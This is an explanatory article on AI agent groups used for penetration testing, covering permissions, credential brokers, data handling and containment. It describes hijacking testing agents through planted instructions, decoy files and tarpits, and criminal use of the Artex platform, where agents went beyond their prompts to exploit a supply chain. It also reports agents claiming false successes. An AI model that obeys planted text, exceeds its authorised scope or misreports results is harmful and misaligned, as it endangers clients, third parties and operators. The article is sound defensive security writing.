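# Penetration testing by groups of AI agents: privileges, sensitive data and containment

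## What is a penetration test run by a group of AI agents?

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, made to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The system's owner, called the client, hires testers who try to break in using a criminal's methods, then write a report explaining how they got in and how to stop others from doing the same. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the test to a health check at the doctor's, which catches high blood pressure early enough to treat it.

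Until a few years ago, people did nearly all penetration testing, using scanners and other tools. Groups of AI agents now do a growing share of it. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can use tools and act on the results. An agent group (also called a cluster or a swarm) is several agents that share a task, their findings or their infrastructure. The operator is whoever runs the agents, which may be a security firm, a cloud company that sells tests as a service, or the client's own security team. The target is the system under attack.

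### Permission, scope and stages

Permission separates a penetration test from a break-in, both in law and in spirit. The usual reference is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, which Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) wrote with colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Rolling Thunder Security's notes on that guide, *NIST SP 800-115*, testing begins only after the system's owner has given explicit written authorisation, and poor planning is the leading reason assessments fail.

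The scope of the authorisation is the systems, actions and times that the client has agreed to. The rules of engagement record the scope in writing, along with forbidden actions, people to contact and conditions for stopping. The Government of British Columbia's *Vulnerability assessment and penetration testing* points out that some tests include phishing staff or walking into the building, so the client has to decide beforehand what is acceptable. The US General Services Administration's guide *Conducting Penetration Test Exercises* (2022) includes a template of these rules for federal testers.

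*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) describes a life cycle that starts with reconnaissance, which means finding out which machines, services and accounts exist. Next come scanning, identifying vulnerabilities, and exploitation, in which the tester uses a vulnerability to get in. The last two stages are post-exploitation, in which the tester finds out how much further an intruder could go, and the report. In practice, testers go through this cycle several times, because a successful attack often reveals machines that nobody had listed.

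Much of the work after the first entry involves privileges and credentials. A privilege is a permission to do something on a system, from reading one file to full administration. A credential is a password, key or token that grants access. A tester who gets into an account with few privileges looks for a way to gain more (privilege escalation) or to move to another machine (lateral movement), often using a credential that somebody left in a file.

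A penetration test is different from a vulnerability scan, though people often confuse the two. NCSC's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services* explains that a scanner lists the client's machines, checks them for vulnerabilities and ranks what it finds. NHS Digital's *Penetration testing* treats the difference as mostly one of intent, because a scan produces a list of things to patch, while a test has a goal, such as reaching a shared folder or an administrator's account. A test usually covers far fewer machines than a scan, but it shows what an intruder could do with the vulnerabilities.

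A red-team exercise tests whether the client's defenders notice and respond to attackers who imitate a particular adversary. It is not always distinguished from a penetration test. Redscan's *Penetration Testing vs Vulnerability Scanning* counts such scenario-based work as a kind of penetration test, and the financial industry calls its version "threat-led penetration testing". The same agents could carry out either, but a red-team exercise also shows whether the attack triggered any alarms, which a list of vulnerabilities would not.

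### How an agent works

A language model only produces text. Turning it into an agent requires an orchestrator, software that runs the model, keeps its memory and issues tool calls (requests to run a given program with given settings). The commands run in a worker, usually a container, which is an isolated, disposable set of programs and files on a larger machine. Workers often have high privileges because many scanning and attack tools need them. Some vendors instead use "orchestrator" for an agent that coordinates others, or "worker" for an agent that carries out a task.

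Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe a simple example of the loop in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*. They told the model that it was an experienced tester and that all its activities were authorised, and gave it its own network address and the target's. On each turn, the model picked out useful findings from the last output, made a plan and wrote its next action. The software converted that text into a tool call, ran the tool and returned the output or error message to the model. The loop ended when the agent got into the target or ran out of time or steps.

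Memory is the difficult part because a model can take in only so much text at once (its context window), and an hour of scanner output soon fills it. Luo and colleagues kept the latest three turns word for word and had the model summarise everything older. Anything a summary omits is lost for the rest of the run. A group of agents usually adds a shared memory, which holds machines, accounts, credentials and results, and which every agent can read and write.

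Operators then limit what the system can do. Under the rule of least privilege, each component gets only the permissions its task needs. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep what runs in it from reaching anything else. Egress control limits, at the network level, which outside addresses a program can reach. An approval gate holds an action until a person permits it. Containment is the general term for such measures, which should keep the agents' effects inside the test's scope even if an agent misbehaves or an outsider hijacks it.

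### A small test from start to finish

An invented client, a chain of dental clinics, has a booking site, a staff portal and a patient database. The rules of engagement allow testing all three on weeknights but forbid changing any records. They exclude the card-payment service, which belongs to another company, and name an engineer to call if something breaks.

The operator gives these rules to a planner, an agent with no tools that can reach the target. The planner splits the job into tasks and writes them to the shared memory. A reconnaissance agent takes the task of mapping the portal and scans the permitted addresses. It finds the portal and a forgotten old copy that is still running. It also finds a link to the payment service, which it notes as out of scope and leaves alone.

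The planner passes the old copy to an exploitation agent, which gets in through a known vulnerability and finds a settings file containing a database password. Trying that password on a live patient database is a serious step, so the action stops at an approval gate until a human tester reads the request and permits one login. The agent records that the login worked and doesn't copy any patient's data. Meanwhile, a second exploitation agent testing the booking site reports that one patient can read another's appointments.

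A validator checks both claims by repeating each attack in a fresh session. The database login works again, but the validator finds no support for the appointment claim. The site had returned a "success" code with an empty page, and the exploitation agent had treated the code as proof. The planner drops the appointment claim, sends the reconnaissance agent back to see what else the old copy connects to, and eventually assembles a report recommending that the clinics retire the copy and change the password.

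The password passed from one agent to the shared memory, then to a human, to the database and to the validator. At every handover, the system had to keep track of where the password came from, which login it opened and who had permitted its use.

### Why operators use groups

A group of agents can test faster than a single agent because its members can work on different parts of a target at once. Each agent can also specialise, with instructions and tools suited to a narrow task. The third reason to use a group is that a single agent's context window is limited. Rapid7, a US security company, reports in *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* that when it gave an agent a whole engagement at once, the results were shallow and scattered.

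Rapid7 divided the scope into chunks, such as a single component or feature, and sent each one separately through enumeration (listing what is there), code review, dynamic testing (attacks on the running system) and reporting. A coordinating agent checks the state of the engagement, chooses the next specialist and processes the results, but does no testing itself. It can also send work back to an earlier stage, for example when code review finds an entry point that enumeration missed. Rapid7 based this logic on its human testers' to-do lists, and it gave routine lookups to ordinary scripts so that they wouldn't take up a model's attention. The software checks each action against the authorised scope, and for now a human tester approves every dynamic test.

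AWS, Amazon's cloud business, leans further towards autonomy with its Security Agent, one of a class of systems it designs to run for hours or days. The system first signs in to the client's application with credentials that the client supplies, then runs several scanners in parallel for basic coverage. It next works through a fixed list of tasks for each common type of weakness. It then plans new tasks based on what it has found so far, looking for unexplored parts of the application and small flaws that combine into a large one. For both the fixed and the new tasks, it uses specialist agents, each set up for one type of risk. Validators check the findings before they go into the report. Some validators are fixed programs, and others are agents that attempt the attack again. AWS says it includes this step because language models produce plausible-sounding findings that still need rigorous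 checking.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) tried to separate the effect of a system's structure from that of its underlying model. It tested an ordinary coding agent with no security features on a public set of 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications. With GPT-5, the plain agent solved 67.3% on average, about ten points below the 76.9% reported for a purpose-built system with three roles on the same model. The gap with another specialised system, on GPT-5.2, was about five points. With the newer GPT-5.5, the plain agent reached 92.3%.

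So on single web applications, a newer model helped more than an elaborate structure. The comparison is rough, because the researchers took the specialised systems' scores from publications and did not rerun the systems. A group of agents also has least to offer on a single web application, where there is no second machine to move to and little to remember. The case for structure is stronger on networks of many machines. But T Y and Nath warn that each channel between agents, and any memory they share, gives an attacker another way in.

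### What the systems can do now

Luo and colleagues ran the most transparent large test of 2026, with 19 models and 300 target servers. Each server had one service with a publicly documented vulnerability that lets an outsider run commands, plus either one or three non-vulnerable services as distractions. The agent knew nothing about the target except its address. It succeeded if it got a working command line on the target in at least one of three tries.

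Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, breaking into 69.3% of the servers with one secure service and 68.7% of those with three. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. The weakest model, released in 2024, broke into 12.0% and 10.7%. The extra services did little to confuse the agents. More capable models generally did better. On the simpler servers, the correlation between success rates and scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.886.

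In 46% of the failures the tools were inadequate, and in 42% the model used a good tool badly, for instance by scanning only the low-numbered ports and missing the vulnerable service on a high one. An operator can add missing tools. Tools can also make up for what a model does not know. Gemini exploited a vulnerability that became public after its training data ended, using a ready-made attack it found in its software library. The newest of the 19 models dates from December 2025, so I expect today's best models to score higher.

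In these tests, single agents attacked single machines that nobody was defending, and the researchers stress that they measured only the first foothold. Agents do worse in longer attacks. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a review by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026. The review found that agents handle separate stages well enough but lose track of credentials, sessions, routes and authorisation when the attack moves from one stage to the next. It cites a benchmark, PentestEval, on which complete attacks succeeded 31% of the time.

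An agent typically errs by working from stale information, filing a password under the wrong machine, or taking output that merely looks right as proof of success. It then passes the mistake on to the agents it works with. The reviewers therefore want every credential an agent finds to have a record of where it came from, who owns it, which target the agent may try it on and when it expires. They also warn against letting one model both carry out an action and judge whether it worked.

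One system in the review, a research design called Incalmo, did far better. It reached its goal in 37 of 40 networks of several machines, while the strongest rival did so in 3. T Y and Nath describe Incalmo as keeping planning, the model of the environment and the map of possible attacks in separate services. The result is consistent with the idea that agents fail because they lack a reliable record of the network, but a comparison of whole systems cannot prove that the record made the difference.

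### From the laboratory to live networks

Benchmark scores depend heavily on how much help the agent gets. AWS reports that its system scored 92.5% on CVE Bench, a collection of 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, when it had explicit instructions about the goal and a grader that confirmed success after each tool call. Without either, a setup AWS considers closer to real conditions, it scored 80%. But the model had recognised some vulnerabilities by name from its training data. With an older model, whose training ended before the benchmark came out, the system scored 65%.

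Results also depend on chance. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, the plain agent on GPT-5 solved 70 challenges on each of two passes, but only 59 were the same. A client who buys one test may therefore miss flaws that another run would find, and AWS suggests merging the findings of several runs.

A high score also doesn't show whether the agent would have done damage in a real system. Test containers are disposable and hold no real customers, so an agent can earn full marks even if it locks out a thousand accounts before it finds the flaw, or would have entered someone else's system if one had been reachable. The scores also don't show how agents behave against defenders who change things mid-attack.

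Some evidence from live systems comes from criminals. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes an investigation by the security firm Check Point into Artex, an open-source platform for authorised testing with groups of agents, which attackers have adopted. In one campaign against cryptocurrency businesses, the agents worked through 292 objectives and exchanged 400,791 messages with no further prompting from their operator. In the attacks Check Point studied, agents broke into real systems and exposed databases and cloud credentials. But the cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing, and the agents sometimes mistook a server's successful reply for a successful theft, the same error the reviewers found in the laboratory.

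Legitimate testers are more cautious than this. Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026) reports that CREST, an industry body, surveyed 26 providers of threat-led tests. About 81% used AI for more than experiments, mostly for reports and reconnaissance. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomous testing allowed it.

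### Who can come to harm

The client is the most obvious party at risk. Agents may lock out its staff, crash a service, leave a change that nobody reverses, or copy private records to places where the client doesn't want them. In the CREST survey, 92% of respondents said sending client information to an outside AI service requires the client's explicit approval.

The operator is also at risk, because its agents read material that other people control. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in this material and the agent obeys it as an instruction. A hijacked agent has attack tools and perhaps credentials, and it may run on the operator's own network. T Y and Nath call a manipulated testing agent "actively dangerous" because an attacker could direct it at targets the operator never chose.

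Those targets may belong to third parties who have not agreed to the test and may not know about it. In the invented example, the payment company is one such third party, and a hosting firm or software supplier could be another. Under the guidance in *Penetration testing* (2016), part of the UK government's service manual, teams that find a vulnerability in someone else's service should contact that organisation's security lead or pass the information to the NCSC. Agents given only a goal may continue the attack instead. In one of the Artex attacks, agents found a way to compromise a software supply chain, the route by which one company's code reaches many others, and used it without a human suggesting it.

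## What privileges and sensitive data do the agents hold?

The damage a group of agents can do depends on what it can reach and use. Its authority comes from four sources: rights on the operator's own machine, test accounts the client supplies, credentials the agents find during the test, and the operator's own secrets. These sources need different treatment mainly because different people control them.

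The operator sets the agents' rights on its own machine, which determine what programs they can run, what traffic they can send and which files they can open. The client controls the test accounts. For example, testing whether one patient can read another's appointments requires two patient accounts, which the client can create, fill with invented data and close when the test ends. If an agent finds a password in a forgotten settings file, that password belongs to whoever runs the service it opens. That person may not know the agents have it, and it usually keeps working until they change it.

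Of the sensitive data that the agents hold, a test needs the operator's secrets least. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined 12 popular open-source tools and found two kinds of secret worth stealing. One is API keys, which a program sends to prove it may use a service such as a model provider's. The other is records of tests against other targets, which can contain credentials, internal documents and unfixed vulnerabilities. A worker needs none of these secrets to run a scan, but in 11 of the 12 tools, an intruder who controlled the worker could reach at least some of them, often because the worker and the orchestrator shared a container.

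Instructions to the model are a weak way to limit an agent's privileges or its access to sensitive data. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test in which agents had 122 sensitive tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases and personal data. The agents sometimes recognised a dangerous request, such as one to destroy a database, but remained highly vulnerable to subtler manipulation. The software and machines around the model therefore have to enforce least privilege, because they can block an action whatever text the model produces.

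In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026) proposes recording the client's permission in a signed digital authorisation that software can check. It names the client, the operator, the engagement and the permitted systems, sets a ceiling on actions and expires on a fixed date. Agents can work within a narrower scope than it grants, but never a wider one. When he tried this on his own open-source tool, it rejected altered authorisations and flagged an expired one, but still began reconnaissance of a main target that the authorisation didn't cover.

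### Why workers get high privileges

Most programs, such as web browsers, let the operating system build their packets, the small units in which data crosses a network. A network scanner often has to build its own, which requires raw packet access, and Linux reserves that access for privileged programs. For example, to work out which operating system a target runs, a scanner sends specially crafted packets and compares the replies, which differ between systems.

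Linux traditionally divided users into root, the administrator who can do anything, and everybody else. According to the documentation for Docker, the software that runs most of the containers discussed here, "capabilities" split root's powers into separate permissions. For example, a web server that just needs to listen on a low-numbered port can be given only that capability.

Pentesting containers get more than that. Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to Docker withholding raw packet access by default, but that doesn't seem to be right. Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* and Red Hat both list 14 capabilities that Docker gives a container by default, including raw packet access. According to SecWiki's *Running nmap as an unprivileged user*, the popular scanner Nmap needs three capabilities. Docker grants all of them by default except network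 administration, the power to change things like firewall rules and network interfaces. Based on these lists, a container that runs Nmap as root should need at most one extra capability.

Pasquini and colleagues list the extra rights that developers have granted in eight tools. Seven add network administration. Three put a container directly on the network of the host machine that runs the containers, so programs inside can reach services meant only for the host. Three give a container control of Docker. Any program with that control can start new containers with whatever rights it specifies, which defeats the purpose of confining it. Another three of the 12 tools have no sandbox. In every tool, the worker's programs run as administrator inside their environment.

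Pasquini and colleagues attribute some of this to convenience. Granting everything is easier than finding out which connections and capabilities each tool needs. Using agents probably makes it more tempting to grant everything, since an agent that meets a permission error may abandon a promising line of attack.

Human testers have long relaxed security rules on their own machines too. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* accepts that test systems may not meet all of an organisation's security requirements, because testers may have to switch off controls that try to block their scans. But the guide dates from 2008 and was written for human testers, who are much less likely than agents to follow instructions that appear in a scanner's output.

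Many scans don't need raw packet access. Nmap's *TCP Connect Scan (-sT)* explains that without it, the scanner makes ordinary connections, like those a browser makes, and learns from the result of each attempt. Most of the workers that Pasquini and colleagues studied run Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes many security tools. Kali's *Packages That Behave Differently With Non-root* separates programs that require privileged access from those that run without it but lose some functions.

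For the functions that do need privileges, Pasquini and colleagues propose a separate worker that exposes one scanning function. The agent runs its ordinary commands in a worker with minimal rights. For a privileged scan, it sends a target and a few common settings to the scanning worker, which runs Nmap and returns the result. The agent can't run anything else there. The request format omits Nmap's scripting option because a script could do almost anything with the scanner's privileges, a danger SecWiki also warns about. The scanning worker's traffic still passes through the same egress control as everything else.

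Someone has to build and maintain a narrow interface for each privileged tool, and the interface may lack a setting that an agent needs to try an unusual approach. But only a few tools require special rights, and the developers know in advance which ones.

### Excess privilege in commercial systems

In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM Research tested two proprietary systems, which they describe in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). One was an assistant that diagnoses and fixes bugs on GitHub, a site where developers keep their code. The other was a platform on which customers build their own agents. Both ran commands that a model had written, as penetration-testing agents do, though neither was a penetration-testing tool.

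The developers of the GitHub assistant had limited it to a list of approved commands, based on those it often used in benchmarks. But some of these commands could start other programs, so the list didn't confine the assistant. From inside its container, the IBM testers could reach the company's internal resources, including cloud storage that held copies of other projects' code.

On the agent-building platform, they found no limits on outbound traffic and few on the requests a program could make to the operating system. The container still held security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Its storage persisted between sessions, so one customer might have read files another had left behind.

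The developers had wrongly assumed that infrastructure which had safely hosted ordinary applications would be good enough for agents, which write new code in response to whatever they read instead of having fixed functions. The monitoring system also missed the malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend running agents under accounts with strictly limited permissions, allowing outbound connections only to named addresses, and removing leftover tools and secrets from containers. They also advise against granting access by role alone. Software should also check whose data an action touches, how sensitive the data is and what the current task requires. This advice is especially suited to penetration testing because the role of "tester" could justify almost any permission. Two systems are too few to establish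 how common these faults are, but they show that a company's internal reviews can miss them.

### Where a patient's record goes

Suppose an agent testing the dental clinics' booking site finds a flaw that returns a row from the patient database, with a name, a date of birth, a phone number and a note about treatment. The row first reaches the worker as a program's output, and may also be saved there in a temporary file. If the operator reuses the worker's storage, as the agent-building platform did, an agent on the next job could find that file.

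The orchestrator then adds the output to the text it sends to the model, usually on another company's servers. This leaves a copy on machines that neither the client nor the operator controls, for as long as the provider's terms allow. The orchestrator may send the same row several times while it remains among the recent turns, and the row can also stay in the summary of older turns. An operator can avoid the provider by running an open model on its own hardware, as the developers of the GitHub assistant did.

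The orchestrator also writes the exchange to its logs. Engineers who would never get access to a patient database can often read the logs of the software they maintain. The operator still has to keep logs, because investigators need them when an agent misbehaves. Eykholt and colleagues want more detailed records of what agents do, and dos Santos wants every claim in a report to be backed by a tool's raw output. The operator could put that output in one protected evidence store and have the ordinary logs refer to it by number.

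If the agent also saves the row to the shared memory, every other agent in the group can read it and send it to the provider again. If the memory is kept after the engagement ends, the row could come up in a test for a different client. The agent may also put a screenshot of the row in the report, which the clinics' managers will pass to developers and suppliers. These people need to know about the flaw but should not see the patient's dental information.

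*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, points out that as agents become more autonomous, there are more data stores to protect and the user can observe less of them. By contrast, a person who runs a single database query can look at both the query and the result.

### Taking less data and deleting it sooner

The simplest way to protect sensitive data is for the agents not to fetch it. An agent can prove it has reached a patient table by counting the rows, which reveals nothing about any one patient. If the client might doubt that the table holds real records, the agent need only fetch one row. Better still, the client can plant an invented patient in the table before the test and ask the agents to retrieve that row. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) follows a similar rule in its experiments, reporting results only as counts,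 status codes and true-or-false values.

Testers may worry that limited proof of a flaw will earn it a modest severity rating, and that the client will then ignore it. To address this, dos Santos scores each finding twice. The demonstrated score has a cap that depends on how far the agent went, from reaching a system, through reading and writing data, to running commands and beyond. The potential score has no cap and reflects what the flaw would allow. An agent that only counts the patients in a table therefore gets a lower demonstrated score than one that copies the whole table, but both get the same potential score.

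Agents will encounter some personal data because they can't know what a page contains before they open it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) calls for masking this data in prompts, logs and reports. For prompts, the masking has to happen between the worker and the model, because if only the report is masked, the model's provider still receives the original data.

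Masking can also hide the flaw if the software replaces every name with the same black bar, because the agent then can't tell that it is looking at somebody else's appointments. Using the same placeholder for each patient throughout the test, such as "patient 17", avoids this. Filters catch card numbers and email addresses more reliably than they catch a sentence about someone's illness, which is another reason to fetch less data.

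Data retention should be settled before the test begins. NIST expects the test plan to cover how testers store the client's data during the test, how they transmit and remove it, and what they keep afterwards. When agents run the test, the data has to be removed from the workers' disks, the logs, the shared memory, the evidence store and any backups. The operator can delete the model provider's copy only if the provider's terms allow it. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore advises clients to look for a clear retention policy and the right to keep their data out of model training. Data-protection law may impose its own limits.

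Keeping clients' data separate matters just as much for any operator with more than one client. RedAmon, one of the tools that Pasquini and colleagues studied, stored every session in full, including the names of targets and any credentials users had typed into the chat. The worker and the orchestrator held the same internal key, and the software didn't check which user a record belonged to, so anything with the key could read every user's sessions.

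An operator can make engagements safer by giving each one its own workers, keys, memory and evidence store. Pasquini and colleagues also suggest carrying as little memory as possible from one engagement to the next. The agents then lose some of what they learned earlier. However, a person could review a general lesson, such as a better way to use a scanner, and add it to the next engagement's instructions without the earlier client's details.

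### Credentials that the model never sees

An agent that holds a password can leak it by printing it, saving it to a log or sending it to a stranger. Many credentials are "bearer" secrets, which work for whoever has them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a service receiving an ordinary API key can't distinguish the intended agent from an intruder who has taken over its software. Agent systems still handle secrets in improvised ways, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

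A credential broker lets an agent use a credential without holding it. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype. The agent opens a session with the broker, a separate program, and says what it wants to do, such as send a certain type of request to a certain address. The broker checks this against its policy and refuses, asks for further approval or issues a handle, a reference that works only in that session and expires after a set time or number of uses. To act, the agent submits the handle with the details of the request. The broker checks them, adds the real credential, sends the request itself and returns the response with any secrets removed. It also records each step in a tamper-evident log.

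The same arrangement works for remote command lines. The broker logs in, runs a command that matches an approved pattern and checks that it has connected to the right machine. An agent that an attacker has manipulated can still misuse its handle within those limits, but it has no password to reveal.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* provides some evidence that the separation works in practice. In its test, the agent's code named the service to call and completed an authenticated call without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated addresses received no credential. The researchers ran the test in their own account, using read-only requests.

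The design fits penetration testing poorly in two ways. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have root on the machine where the broker runs, but pentesting workers routinely run as root, some of them with access to the host. The broker should therefore run on a different machine, or at least well outside anything the worker can reach. Their broker also checks that the body of a web request has the expected form, but testers often need to send requests in a form that the developers didn't expect. For a test account, the operator could restrict requests to a set address and account but leave their contents unrestricted.

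Even with a perfect broker, an agent that can't read an administrator's password can still delete whatever the administrator's account lets it delete. The account behind the handle should therefore have few privileges, and its credential should be short-lived. A cloud service can issue a credential for a particular running program and replace it automatically, so a stolen copy soon stops working. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that such a credential identifies the program but not the person it acts for, and concludes that no type of credential is enough alone. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes a "wallet" that, like the broker, keeps the raw credential from the agent. It adds that every refusal should look identical, so that an attacker can't learn the policy by trial and error.

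### Credentials that the agents find

A broker can hide the passwords that the client supplies, but a password discovered during the test has usually reached the worker, and often the model, before anyone knows it exists. The operator can limit the spread with software that scans the worker's output for anything that looks like a credential, moves it into the broker and gives the model a label instead, such as "database password from the old portal's settings file". The agent can then use the label to plan and to request a login. The scan will miss some passwords, especially those written in ordinary sentences.

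The label should include the record that the California reviewers recommended for every credential. Finding a credential doesn't give anyone permission to use it. If the clinics' settings file also contains a key for the out-of-scope payment service, the agents should report the key and never try it. For credentials within the scope, a single approved login is normally enough to show that the credential works. The agents shouldn't try the password on every other machine they know about unless the rules of engagement allow it.

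If a discovered credential gives access to a critical system or sensitive data, the operator should tell the client's contact immediately, since a criminal may have found it too. In the test report, the operator should describe where the credential was and what it gave access to, without printing it in full. After the test, the client should change every credential the agents found, including those they never used, because copies may remain in the operator's logs or with the model provider.

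### The permissions for one web-application test

Suppose the dental chain orders a test of only its booking site, over two weeknights, and an agent finds a password for the patient database. The operator could allocate the permissions as follows.

| Permission | Who needs it | For how long | Worst result if misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send web requests to the booking site | The general worker, through egress control | The two test windows | The site fails and patients can't book |
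| Send raw packets to the site's address | The scanning worker only | The first hour | Forged traffic disrupts the network or helps an intruder reach the operator's machine |
| Use two invented patient accounts | The broker, for the exploitation agent and the validator | Until the test ends | A flaw in the site lets the agents read or change real appointments |
| Use a receptionist's test account | The broker, for one task on staff permissions | One evening | The agents cancel appointments or copy patient details in bulk |
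| Use the discovered database password | The broker, for the exploitation agent and then the validator | One approved login each, to count rows | The agents copy or destroy the whole patient database |
| Use the model provider's API key | The orchestrator | Until the test ends, with a spending limit | A thief runs models at the operator's expense and in its name |
| Read and write the shared memory | The agents on this test | Until the agreed deletion date | A false entry misleads the whole group, or private data spreads through it |
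| Read the evidence and write the report | The reporting agent and the human tester | Until the agreed deletion date | An attacker gets a list of the clinics' unfixed weaknesses |
| Read other clients' reports | Nobody | Never | One hijacked test exposes every client |

The client's choice of receptionist account strongly affects how much patient data the agents can see. If the clinics supply an ordinary staff login to save time, the agents can see every real patient from the start. The broker will protect the password, but the account should never have had that access. A login that opens only a branch with invented patients would test the same permissions with much less risk.

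## Can the system under test take over the agents?

All of these permissions are based on the assumption that the agents keep working for the operator. But an agent spends most of a test reading text and opening files from the target, so anyone who controls the target can choose much of what the agent sees. Several groups of researchers have taken over penetration-testing agents this way.

Developers can protect most other agents by limiting what the agents do with untrusted material. An assistant that sorts email, for instance, doesn't need to run attached programs, so its developers can forbid that. A penetration-testing agent would be of little use under such a rule. It reads the target's pages and error messages to decide what to try next, downloads files that a real intruder would steal, and sometimes runs a program it has found because it sees no other way to open a protected file.

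A hijacked agent is hard to detect during a penetration test. In *Red Teaming the AI Red-team*, slides from when their audit covered 10 tools instead of 12, Pasquini and Bazyli argue that telling "hacking the target" from "hacking you" is harder than the equivalent problem in other settings. Fetching unfamiliar code and connecting to unfamiliar machines are normal steps in a test, but a hijacked agent would do the same things. T Y and Nath similarly argue that an authorised scan and an unauthorised one may differ only in the address, so a filter that judges commands by their wording has little basis for telling them apart.

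### An attacker who controls only the target

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the target and doesn't know who the operator is or which tool the operator uses. The attacker's main goal is to run commands on the operator's own machine. Stealing the operator's secrets, or using the operator's agents to attack other people, counts as a partial success.

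As an example of a hostile target, Pasquini and colleagues give a cyber conflict in which the side under attack hacks back. A test that the client has asked for carries some of the same risk, because a client doesn't always control everything on its own systems. A criminal may already have got into the dental clinics' forgotten copy of the staff portal and left something harmful there for the next visitor. If patients can upload documents to the booking site, any of them can put a file where an agent will read it.

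The researchers assumed a fairly careful operator. If a tool offered an optional sandbox or guardrail (a check meant to block forbidden actions or inputs), they turned it on. They also assumed the operator emptied the worker between tests and changed any default passwords, but not that a person was approving the agents' actions.

They argue that a system which can contain a manipulated agent can also contain one that goes wrong by itself, since a planning error could lead to the same unsafe actions that an attacker tries to cause. That seems right for harm to the operator or third parties, but not for harm to the client, because this threat model treats the target as the enemy. An agent that deletes the clinics' appointments by mistake crosses no boundary that the model is meant to protect.

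### From planted instructions to decoy files

Early attacks on these agents used prompt injection and were often developed as a defence against AI attackers. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes Mantis, a program that defenders install on machines agents might attack. Mantis runs fake services with obvious weaknesses next to the real ones. When an agent breaks into a fake service, Mantis adds instructions to the reply that are visible to the model but hidden from a person viewing it. Waiting for the break-in gives the defender some evidence that the visitor is hostile. Pasquini et al. also found that agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress.

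The instructions came in two versions. The "counterstrike" version led the agent to give the defender control of the machine running the agent. The "tarpit" version sent the agent into an endless tree of fake folders to look for a file that didn't exist, while its operator paid for the model's time. The researchers never saw an agent turn back from the tarpit. They tested Mantis against three open-source agents using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report that it worked over 95% of the time. Mantis was defending training machines rated "very easy", which the researchers chose because an agent that can quickly find a real way in is the hardest to distract.

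In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky of Ben Gurion University also got agents to run untrusted code, as part of a wider set of traps for AI attackers. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked CAI, an open-source testing tool made by Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics. Planted instructions worked in 128 of 140 attempts and took about 20 seconds on average. CAI already labelled outside text as data that the model should not obey, but the model seemed to treat the label as a sign that the text was trustworthy.

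Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then combined four defences: a sandbox, a filter on web content, a block on writing certain kinds of script, and checks on the model's input and output. After that, none of the 140 attempts worked. But some of these defences check for features of the attacks used in the test, so the result doesn't show how well they would work against new attacks. The researchers call the protection fragile because each new ability in a model could open a way around it.

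According to Pasquini and colleagues, by 2026 models and defences could reliably identify planted instructions, which made this kind of attack mostly ineffective. Pasquini also led the work on Mantis, so he had no obvious reason to understate how well the method works, but the new paper gives no figures to support the claim. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition to attack AI agents of many kinds, provides some outside support. Instructions that openly told an agent to break its rules succeeded in 3.4% of about 50,000 attempts. That rate is low, but an attacker who controls a target can try again on every page. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, 20 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

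Pasquini and colleagues replaced the planted instructions with a decoy file. The attacker leaves a file on the target that looks necessary for getting any further, along with other material that makes it believable. Without any instruction from the attacker, the agent decides to download the file and then to run it, which gives the attacker control of the worker.

The agents usually inspect the file first, but they find nothing wrong because it works as expected and contains no openly malicious code. The researchers compare this to phishing, in which the victim acts on a convincing story. Because the file contains no planted instructions, a filter that searches for them won't help.

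### What happened in 180 runs

To measure how often this works, Pasquini and colleagues made three decoys and tried them on 10 of their 12 tools with six of the strongest models then available. Three were proprietary (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three were open models that anyone can download (Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They left out Artemis and nebula because they couldn't reproduce them faithfully. For the other 10, they copied each tool's instructions to the model and its main tool interfaces into a common framework. They ran each combination of tool, model and decoy once, for a total of 180 runs.

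Each run began with two fresh containers, one for the target and one for the agent. The researchers told the agent to carry out a full penetration test. The run ended when the agent ran the decoy, said it had finished or reached 70 turns. Running the decoy created a marker file in the agent's container, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's account.

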